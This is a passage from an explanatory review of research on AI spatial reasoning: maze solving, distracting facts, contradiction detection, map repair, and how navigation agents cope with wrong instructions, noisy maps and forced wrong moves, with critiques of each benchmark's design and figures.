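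An answer also counts only if it exactly matches the stored route, even though the mazes contain loops and often allow several routes. GPT-5-mini's results suggest that this rule affects scores. In a separate task, the model made no errors when comparing distances along the paths of 5 × 5 mazes given as lists. It could evidently find short paths in a list, but it matched the stored route in only 30% of the 5 × 5 mazes.

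*Lost in Aggregation* (Jiang, Luo and Meng, 2026) offers better evidence that reading is part of the problem. It compares four formats: a description in words, a list of the coordinates of the open squares, a text map like the grid above, and an image. For the small maze, the coordinate list would be (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (3,1), (3,2) and (3,3). Neither the list nor the text map states which squares connect, so the model has to infer this in either format. The main difference is that the list gives each square's position, while with the text map the model has to find it by counting.

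The table shows the share of mazes solved, out of 150 small ones for each score.

| Model | Coordinates | Words | Text map | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70% | 53% | 30% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 18% | 2% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 9% | 14% | 0% |
| Average | 34% | 27% | 15% | 7% |

DeepSeek-V3 solved more than twice as many mazes from coordinates as from the text map, which fits the idea that counting positions is difficult. For GPT-4o, the two formats differed by only one maze. The image scores are hard to interpret because DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B accept only text. GPT-4o accepts images but solved none of the mazes from them.

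In larger mazes, the three models could list the open squares in a given row 92% to 100% of the time when using the coordinate list. Jiang and colleagues did not ask the same question about the text map, which would have tested directly whether the models can read it.

### Why legal moves do not add up to a route

In every combination of model and format, at least 62% of the moves were legal, even when almost no route succeeded. One reason is that each additional move adds another chance of an error. If each move had a 90% chance of being legal, a 20-move route would be legal throughout only 12% of the time.

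A legal move can also lead to a dead end, as when a traveller in the small maze comes down to (3,2) and turns towards (3,1). The mazes in this study have no loops, so only one branch at each junction leads to the exit. When asked about single junctions in 10 × 10 mazes, the models chose the right branch 48% of the time. The researchers estimate that a route has about 5.5 junctions, and 0.48 to the power of 5.5 is about 2%, which matches the models' actual success rate.

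Jiang and colleagues think this is only part of the explanation, because the models chose correctly at only 30% of junctions when they planned a whole route. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of combining several skills over a long plan. But a single wrong turn could also produce it. After a wrong turn, the right choice at every later junction is to go back, which the models almost never did, so one mistake can count several times if the 30% includes those later junctions.

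The models also lost track of their position. In 3 × 3 mazes, 8% of their moves jumped to a square not next to the previous one, compared with 38% in 20 × 20 mazes. Moves into walls never exceeded 8% of all moves. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar fault in the Manhattan model.

In another test, a program walked along the corridors, backed out of dead ends and asked GPT-4o only which branch to take. Success in 10 × 10 mazes rose from 0% to 80%. However, a program that backs out of dead ends will eventually find the exit even if it picks branches at random, so the result needs a comparison with random choices.

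All three main models are from 2024. In a small test with 15 mazes of each size, o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 40% on 7 × 7 mazes and 7% on 10 × 10 mazes. Stronger models may manage larger mazes, so these sizes are a poor guide to the limits of late-2026 models.

### Extra facts that leave the answer alone

Suppose a text states that the Market is east of the School and the Harbour is north of the Market, then asks where the Harbour is from the School. The answer is north-east. Shi, Zhang and Lipani (2022), in *StepGame*, added three kinds of distracting fact to questions like this:

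- **Irrelevant facts** branch off the chain of places, such as "the Station is south of the Market".
- **Disconnected facts** concern places with no link to the chain, such as "the Bakery is west of the Library".
- **Supporting facts** offer another way to reach the answer, such as "the Mill is north of the School" and "the Harbour is east of the Mill".

All of these facts can be true of the same town, so none of them changes the answer.

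The 2022 study tested small networks built or adapted for such puzzles, not chatbots. They were trained on stories without distractions and tested on stories with them. The best network answered 86% of one-step questions correctly but only 31% of five-step questions, where guessing among the nine possible answers would score 11%. That drop combines the effects of distractions and longer chains.

The three kinds of fact may also affect models differently. An irrelevant fact can lead a model to reason from information that doesn't help, while a supporting fact gives it another way to reach the answer. StepGame mixes the three kinds at random, so its average score could understate the harm some of them do. Adding one kind at a time to the same question would show the effect of each.

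A bigger problem with the original scores is that 14 of the benchmark's 214 sentence patterns contain mistakes, as Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024) reported in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*. For example, one sentence describes a place as above and to the right of another, but the benchmark also used it when the intended position was below and to the right. Faulty sentences appear in 8% of one-step questions and 54% of ten-step questions without distractions, and in 20% and 74% with them.

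A false statement about the Bakery does no harm, because the answer doesn't depend on it. But if the text wrongly puts the Harbour west of the Mill, a fact needed for the answer is false and contradicts the rest of the story. A low score on the original distracting questions is therefore weak evidence that a model is easily distracted.

The 2024 study also tested GPT-4 on corrected questions without distractions. With a basic prompt, it answered every one-step question correctly but only 25% of ten-step questions. Prompting it to follow the chain and calculate coordinates raised the ten-step score to 65%. Each score is based on only 20 questions, and the scores don't measure how well GPT-4 ignores irrelevant facts.

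### Judging a claim against a scene

Other tests check whether models notice contradictions. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) uses a benchmark called SpaceConflict, which contains pairs of claims about photographs and videos. One claim in each pair fits the scene, and a single edit makes the other false. For example, "the chair is left of the table" might become "the table is left of the chair". The model sees each claim separately and must label it supported, contradictory or unknown.

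Scoring by pairs exposes models that favour one answer. A model that always answered "supported" would get half of the paired claims right, but never both claims in a pair. A model that guessed at random among the three answers would get both right in about 11% of pairs. With thinking turned off where possible, GPT-5.4 got both right in 44% of pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 in 42%, and the best model, Qwen3.6-27B, in 52%.

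These failures could come from the models' vision rather than their grasp of contradictions. GPT-5.4 completed 85% of the pairs that required combining two relations, but only 38% of those that depended on one fact. The two groups use different scenes and edits, so their scores are not directly comparable, but combining relations does not seem to have been the main difficulty.

A second experiment tested whether the model could use a fact it knew. Qwen3.5-9B looked at a scene and counted objects, such as chairs. In a separate request, it had to give the new number after a described series of changes. It got the original count right in 100 of 160 cases but failed to update it correctly in 50 of those 100. When Zhang and Lu gave it the original count, it solved all 50. The larger Qwen3.5-27B had the same problem in only 11 of 96 cases.

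Repeating the fact was not enough. In a similar test with positions, Qwen3.5-9B got 37 of 47 cases right when the prompt stated the starting position, but only 9 when it included the same word marked as irrelevant. Lepori and colleagues' models showed a similar weakness when they built a map from a walk but then failed to use it.

SpaceConflict also makes the task easier by pointing to the claim in question. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash, 2026) required models to find the contradiction themselves. Each test pair showed two views of a room, with one object in the second view replaced by its image from a third angle so that it no longer fitted the first view. People identified the object in 84.8% of 615 pairs. The best model, GPT-5, identified it in 34.2%, compared with 7.9% for guessing, and giving it more time to reason did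 not help.

### Tracing a conflict in a written map

Conflicts can also arise when a model builds a map from text, because a sentence it misreads can contradict one it reads correctly. *Constructing coherent spatial memory in LLM agents through graph rectification* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents LLM-MapRepair, a system designed to find and fix these conflicts. It looks for different places with the same name, several paths that leave one place in the same direction, and impossible layouts, such as two places on the same spot.

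One real conflict comes from the text adventure game *Zork II*:

1. The player goes north from a deep ford and reaches a ledge in a ravine.
2. If the return path runs in the opposite direction, the ford must be south of the ledge.
3. Later, the player goes down from the ledge and reaches the ford.
4. The map now has two directions for the same return journey, south and down.

Zhang and colleagues treat "down" as the error and "south" as the correct label, but a path that climbs as it goes north would fit both records. The records conflict only if every return path reverses the outward direction, and winding or sloping paths may not. In the same game, two paths lead north from the carousel room, one to a marble hall and one to a topiary. Both records can be accurate because the room spins. To avoid such cases, the researchers removed 160 of the 1,673 links in their collection of game maps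 before testing.

Other errors stay hidden for longer. Suppose a model reads these facts about the toy town in order, but misreads the second as "south":

1. The Market is east of the School.
2. The Harbour is north of the Market.
3. The Mill is north of the School.
4. The Harbour is east of the Mill.

The first three facts are consistent, but with the fourth, the Harbour is south-east of the School by the route through the Market and north-east of it by the route through the Mill.

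LLM-MapRepair traces the two routes back to the last point they share, the School, and treats the four links after it as links that may be wrong. It ranks them by how many places lie beyond each link, how many conflicts involve it and how many conflicting routes use it. Because the system keeps a history of the map, the model can look up the text each link came from and find that the second fact puts the Harbour to the north. The model could not tell which link to correct from the map alone, because moving the Mill south of the School would also remove the conflict.

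In a test on 1,160 invented maps, this tracing ruled out an average of 48% of the links. The remaining links still included the real error 81% of the time.

### What the repairs achieved

A later version of the paper tests the system on maps that GPT-4.1 had built from 42 text adventure games. These maps contained 534 conflicts. The table shows how many conflicts remained after each repair method and how many correct links the maps lost. "Ranking" means the system showed the model which links to check first, and "history" means the model could look up and undo earlier changes.

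| Method | Conflicts left | Correct links lost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 609 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 with ranking | 396 | 86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | 874 | 32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with ranking and history | 625 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash alone | 841 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash with ranking | 572 | 69 |
| Deleting every link in a conflict | 98 | 56 |

All three models made the maps less consistent when they worked alone. The table shows each model's best result with help. Even in these results, only GPT-5.5 clearly reduced the number of conflicts, while Gemini and Claude still added some.

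The simple deletion rule left far fewer conflicts than any model. Zhang and colleagues argue that models are preferable when preserving the map matters. This is true of Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.5 with ranking did worse than the rule on both measures. Counting conflicts also doesn't fully measure a map's quality, because a map with no links has no conflicts.

The researchers also applied the full LLM-MapRepair system to two chapters of the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. An expert's map of these chapters has 35 places and 34 links. GPT-4.1 found 85.7% of the places and 32.4% of the links on its own, and 94.3% and 88.2% with the system.

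The system also added many surplus entries, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Its final map had 143 places and 144 links, about four times as many as the expert's, while GPT-4.1 alone had produced 47 places and 49 links. The system raised the number of correct links from 11 to 30, but the number that matched nothing on the expert's map rose from about 38 to 114, so the share of correct links stayed at a little over a fifth. The researchers attribute the surplus to the way the system converts the novel's vague descriptions into fixed directions and rough distances.

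## Wrong instructions given to navigating agents

In vision-and-language navigation, an agent uses images from its camera to follow written directions through a building. A typical instruction is to leave a bathroom, go right, turn left at a big clock and wait by a bed.

Most of the tests below use Room-to-Room (R2R), a collection of written routes through 3D scans of real buildings. The agent jumps between fixed viewpoints in the original version, but a harder version, R2R-CE, removes that restriction and has it go forward 25 cm, turn 15 degrees or stop at each step.

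Some of these agents, including NaVid, Uni-NaVid, StreamVLN and AwareVLN, are large language models adapted to accept images and choose movements. Others, such as BEVBert (2023) and ETPNav (2024), are much smaller networks that draw a map as they go. The smaller systems are still competitive. *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists success rates on R2R-CE of 59% for BEVBert, 57% for StreamVLN and 60% for its own agent, which has fewer than half a billion parameters. General-purpose models can now do better without navigation training. In *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 completed 82 of 100 R2R-CE trips. All these scores come from ordinary instructions.

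### One wrong word

Taioli, Rosa and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, tested BEVBert, then the leading agent on R2R-CE, with mistakes that people might make. They introduced three kinds:

- **Direction:** they replaced a direction with its opposite, such as "left" for "right" or "into" for "out of".
- **Object:** they replaced an object with one that often shares a room with it, such as a sofa for a chair.
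- **Room:** they replaced a room with one that is often next to it, such as a bathroom for a bedroom.

They also trained a detector to find the mistakes. Its detection score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong instruction as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Mistakes in the instruction | Success rate | Relative drop | Detection score |
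|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 53% | 18.64% | 0.58 |
| Object | 56% | 8.47% | 0.74 |
| Room | 58% | 6.66% | 0.80 |
| Room and object | 57% | 11.47% | 0.91 |
| All three | 52% | 30.64% | 0.94 |

The success rates seem to be averages over trips with the original and altered instructions. The direction test has 3,218 trips, but this part of R2R-CE has only 1,839, so the test must count both versions of each trip. If so, a direction error lowered success from about 58% to 48%, an object error from 58% to 54% and a room error from 60% to 56%.

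Direction errors were therefore the most harmful single type of mistake, just as reversed headings did the most harm to the text-only model's final position in the invented city. A wrong turn changes the route, while an instruction that names the wrong object still gives the correct turns. The category also includes swaps such as "go around" for "go back", so the 18.64% is not due to left-right swaps alone.

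Earlier diagnostic studies used agents that jump between fixed viewpoints. In 2021, Zhu and colleagues masked different kinds of words and found that indoor agents used both object and direction words. In 2023, Yang and colleagues cut trips short and added a simple instruction to test one skill at a time, such as turning or finding a room. Taioli and colleagues suggest that direction words matter more to freely moving agents because fixed viewpoints already restrict where an agent can go.

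### Why wrong turns are hard to detect

The detector compares the instruction with the views along the agent's completed route. This can reveal a wrong room or object, such as a sofa in the instruction when the agent passes only chairs. But if the instruction has the wrong direction, such as "left", and the agent follows it, the agent's movement matches the instruction and the views show no evidence of the error.

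The first sign of trouble is that the big clock never appears. But the clock would also be missing if the speaker had named the wrong object, so the agent can't tell from its absence which word is wrong. If the wrong turn comes near the end of the instruction, there may be no later landmark to check for. A simpler program that only checked whether the named rooms and objects had come into view scored 0.50 on direction errors, no better than guessing.

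The training may also have limited the detector's performance on direction errors. Taioli and colleagues trained it on instructions with all three mistakes at once, so it could learn to rely on the rooms and objects and make little use of the directions. Training it on direction errors alone would show how much of the difficulty comes from the task itself.

The detector did not locate mistakes very precisely. For direction errors, its predicted position was off by an average of 8.1 tokens (words or parts of words) in instructions of about 32 tokens, compared with 10.5 for random guesses. It was still useful for checking the original R2R-CE instructions. It flagged 25 of the 1,839, and 8 of those contained real mistakes.

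### Correcting the instruction on the way

In *IMAC-AgriVLN*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) added a checker that works during the trip, unlike a detector that needs the whole route. It compares the instruction with the current camera image and rewrites any word it flags as wrong. They tested it on simulated trips by farm robots, using open language and vision models with 32 billion parameters. They made three altered versions of each of the 1,560 original instructions, one with a wrong adjective, one with a wrong noun and one with a wrong verb.

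Without the checker, the agent's success rate fell from 23% to 10% or 11%, depending on the type of mistake in the instructions. People's success rate on the same task fell from 87% to 79% with wrong adjectives, 80% with wrong nouns and 71% with wrong verbs. The test ends a trip once the agent has departed from the correct actions for four seconds, which leaves it almost no chance to recover from a mistake. The test therefore measures whether an agent avoids mistakes.

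The checker identified 57% of the wrong nouns but only 15% of the wrong verbs and 9% of the wrong adjectives. Verbs such as "rotate" and "go" describe how the robot should move, so the low rate for verbs is consistent with the finding that wrong movements are harder to spot than wrong things.

With the checker, average success rose from 10% to 14% on faulty instructions but fell from 23% to 21% on correct ones. Based on these rounded figures, the checker would raise overall success only if more than about a third of all instructions were wrong.

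A checker can do harm when it corrects the wrong word. In one failure, the altered instruction told the robot to "move", instead of "rotate", until it found a person. The person was to the left, outside the camera's view, and the camera showed only a cornfield. The checker wrongly identified "person" as the mistake and replaced it with "cornfield". The robot then found the cornfield in front of it, treated the first step as complete, and soon stopped.

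An object missing from one image is therefore weak evidence of a mistake. The agent should look around before reporting that an object isn't there, as Su and colleagues require. Another option is to ask a person. In *AVERT-VLN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a separate monitor compares the trip so far with the instruction and requests help when the two don't match. This raised success rates for all three types of agent tested, but someone must be available to answer.

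### Following a wrong direction is not always a fault

In the toy town, an agent without a map does what it was asked when it follows the friend's faulty directions and turns south at the Market. An agent that ignores direction words would avoid this mistake, but it would also ignore every correct direction. A drop in success after a direction is reversed can therefore be a sign that the agent follows instructions.

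*What Should a Navigator Remember?* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separately measured whether agents obey the instruction. The researchers chose 82 R2R-CE trips that begin with a left or right turn, reversed only that word in the instruction, and recorded which way each agent went. Their own agent uses two 8-billion-parameter models. CA-Nav uses a language model only to split the instruction into steps.

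| Agent | Followed the correct word | Followed the reversed word | Went the original way despite the reversed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' agent | 83% | 71% | 22% |
| AwareVLN | 92% | 44% | 55% |
| CA-Nav | 65% | 27% | 67% |

An agent that always obeyed would score 100% in both of the first two columns. One that ignored the word would make the same turn each time, so its two scores would add up to about 100%. CA-Nav's scores add up to 91%, so there is no evidence that the word affected its turn. AwareVLN's add up to 135%, so the word had some effect.

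AwareVLN may have acted reasonably when it didn't follow the reversed direction. The researchers checked that there was room to walk that way, but the rest of the instruction still described the original route. If the instruction said "left" but also mentioned a kitchen, and a kitchen was visible on the right, going right was sensible.

*NavBind* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2026) removes this conflict by making both instructions correct. It uses pairs of routes that share a stretch and then split, for example where one turns left and the other goes up the stairs. The routes come from R2R-CE and RxR-CE, a similar benchmark with longer instructions. At each of 3,252 such forks, the model received the same history and camera view with each instruction in turn. It passed if it gave the next few moves on each branch a higher probability with that branch's instruction than with the other one.

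A model that ignored the instruction would pass about 25% of the time by chance. StreamVLN passed at 80% of the forks and FutureNav at 71%, although their reported success rates on ordinary trips are almost identical. Uni-NaVid passed at only 29%, despite having the highest reported success rate of the four models on RxR-CE. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that a model takes the branch it is told to take, because the model may often guess correctly from the building's layout.

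Sun and colleagues also point out that *Mind the Error!* does not guarantee that its altered instructions describe a possible route. If "left" leads into a wall, the agent's next move is weak evidence of whether it understood the word.

### Masked words and changes of style

People can still follow instructions despite most everyday variation in how they are written. In *NavTrust*, Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) tested three agents on instructions with capitalised words, masked words and four new writing styles. These changes are all meant to preserve meaning. The table shows the change in success rate on RxR, in percentage points.

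| Change | NaVid | Uni-NaVid | ETPNav |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important words in capitals | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| 50% masking | −12 | −21 | −28 |
| Friendly or novice style | −13 to −18 | −24 to −27 | −26 to −33 |
| Professional or formal style | −22 to −26 | −31 to −36 | −37 to −40 |

The success rate of ETPNav, the small system, fell the most, from about 56% with the original instructions to below 20% with formal ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that its small text encoder had learned only a narrow range of instructions. Size doesn't fully explain the drop, since Uni-NaVid's success rate also fell far more than NaVid's.

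Masking all the words that the researchers describe as non-essential left the agents moving almost at random. Either some of those words were needed, or the mask symbols confused the agents. The result does show that Uni-NaVid's behaviour depends on its instructions in some way, even though it barely responded to them at the forks in NavBind.

NavTrust's style results have a similar weakness. Llama 3.1 rewrote the instructions, and the researchers do not describe checking that it kept details such as left and right turns the same. Peng and colleagues did check this when they had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite 200 R2R-CE instructions in four ways. AwareVLN's success rate was 59% with the originals, between 61% and 63% with three of the rewrites, including a terse version and a chatty one, and 50% with the fourth, which described the landmarks in different words. The two studies used different agents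 and instructions, but the contrast suggests that unintended changes in meaning may account for some of the losses in NavTrust.

Translation also preserves an instruction's meaning, and ETPNav, the small system, handled it better than Uni-NaVid. ETPNav, which had learned from instructions in several languages, succeeded on 54% to 60% of trips in English, Hindi and Telugu. Uni-NaVid, which had learned mostly from English instructions, succeeded on 59% of trips in American English but 12% in Hindi and 11% in Telugu.

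A language model can also rewrite an unusual instruction in a familiar style before the agent receives it. When Jiang and colleagues tried this on a real robot in a laboratory, Uni-NaVid took 33 steps instead of 55 to follow a professional-style instruction. ETPNav, which had failed with that instruction, reached the destination in 49 steps. Both had taken 25 steps with the original wording.

### A damaged map

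Some robots have a map of the building before they set out, and the map can be wrong even if the instruction is right. *NavOne* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small system of the same name that reads an instruction and an overhead map, and draws the whole route at once. The map has three layers, which show the building's colours, the open floor and the type of object in each spot. The researchers damaged all three layers together by adding noise to the colours, switching random cells between open and blocked, and giving random cells the wrong object label.

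| Noise level | Success, trained on clean maps | Success, trained on noisy maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.471 | 0.483 |
| 5% | 0.448 | 0.474 |
| 10% | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| 20% | 0.368 | 0.442 |
| 30% | 0.297 | 0.420 |

On test maps with 30% noise, the standard version lost 17.4 percentage points, while a version trained on maps with 10% noise lost only 6.3. The noise-trained version's small advantage on clean maps, about 12 of the 1,003 test routes, could be due to chance.

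Random noise is fairly easy to filter out, because the cells around a wrong label are mostly right. NavOne divides its map into patches of 256 cells (16 × 16). If a patch is entirely floor and 30% of its cells get random labels, about 180 cells are still labeled "floor". The other 77 or so are spread over 41 categories, about two each, so a model that uses the most common label will nearly always be right.

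Real maps also have errors that averaging over neighbouring cells would not correct, such as a missing doorway or a mislabelled room. NavOne plans its route without looking at the building, so it can't detect that a doorway on the map has become a wall. Noise training makes it better at reading a speckled map but does not train it to identify when the map is wrong.

### Recovering from a wrong move

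A text-only model given the faulty directions to the Harbour cannot check them, however long it reasons, unless its prompt also contains a map. An agent that can see gets new evidence at every step, so it can turn back when it finds railway platforms instead of boats.

Huang and colleagues' agent, for example, keeps track of which parts of the instruction it has carried out. When the researchers forced it to take a wrong turn, the next part was to walk straight past a cabinet. No cabinet was in sight, so the agent returned to a place it had noticed before the wrong turn and continued from there. It also dropped the detour from its record of the trip, so the mistake did not affect later decisions.

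Over the whole test, forced wrong moves lowered this agent's success rate from 76.4% to 75.5%. A version without progress tracking fell from 74.2% to 72.3%. Both losses are small and differ by only one percentage point, so the scores are limited evidence of how much tracking helps. The example is stronger evidence of how the agent recovers.

In *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test on R2R. For the first one, two or three moves, they forced the agent to take the move it considered least likely to be right. They compared ScaleVLN, which learned by imitating expert routes, with NavGRPO, a version of ScaleVLN that they trained further by trial and error. In this training, NavGRPO made eight attempts at each instruction and learned from which ones reached the goal and how directly. SPL again gives less credit for longer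 routes.

| Forced wrong moves | ScaleVLN success | NavGRPO success | ScaleVLN SPL | NavGRPO SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.4% | 81.9% | 70.0% | 72.7% |
| 1 | 74.8% | 77.4% | 59.1% | 67.0% |
| 2 | 75.7% | 76.5% | 54.3% | 65.1% |
| 3 | 74.2% | 75.4% | 47.8% | 62.7% |

Trial-and-error training made recovery from wrong moves more efficient but not more likely. After three wrong moves, SPL fell by 10 points for NavGRPO, which was trained this way, and by 22 for ScaleVLN. Success rate fell by 6.5 points for NavGRPO and 5.2 for ScaleVLN. Li and colleagues conclude more broadly that the training makes the agent much more robust.

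Both agents recovered far better than the Manhattan models trained on shortest paths, which usually failed to complete a trip after a single detour. The agents could see where they were, but they also had a correct instruction to return to and much shorter trips, so the comparison can't show how much sight helped.

An agent that can see its surroundings may still fail to turn back after a mistake. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, 11 of Claude Opus 5.5's 18 failures came from choosing a wrong branch or object and never undoing the choice. In one case, the instruction mentioned the leftmost door. The agent took the open door in front of it, although another doorway was visible on a different wall, and did not go back even after passing a painting that was on the wrong side.

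Agents also need to remember what they have passed. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) tests four agents with some of their stored images blurred. AwareVLN's success rate fell from 58% to 49% with half of the images blurred, and to 16% with 90% blurred. *CorrectNav* (2025), an agent trained on corrections of its own mistakes, held up best, with its success rate falling from 56% to 50% and then to 36%. That training may have helped, but the agents also differ in other ways.

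Recovering from a wrong instruction is harder than recovering from a forced move. After a forced move, the agent can go back and follow the instruction. If the instruction has "left" where it should have "right", returning to the junction is not enough, because the agent must also work out which word is wrong and disobey it.

The reversed-turn test by Peng and colleagues comes closest to measuring how often an agent follows a wrong instruction, notices the mistake and comes back. When the first turn in the instructions was reversed, AwareVLN still reached the original destination on 38 of the 82 trips. But on 45 trips it ignored the reversed word and went the original way, so all 38 successes could have come from those trips. Counting the successes among the 36 trips on which it obeyed the reversed word would show how often it recovered.
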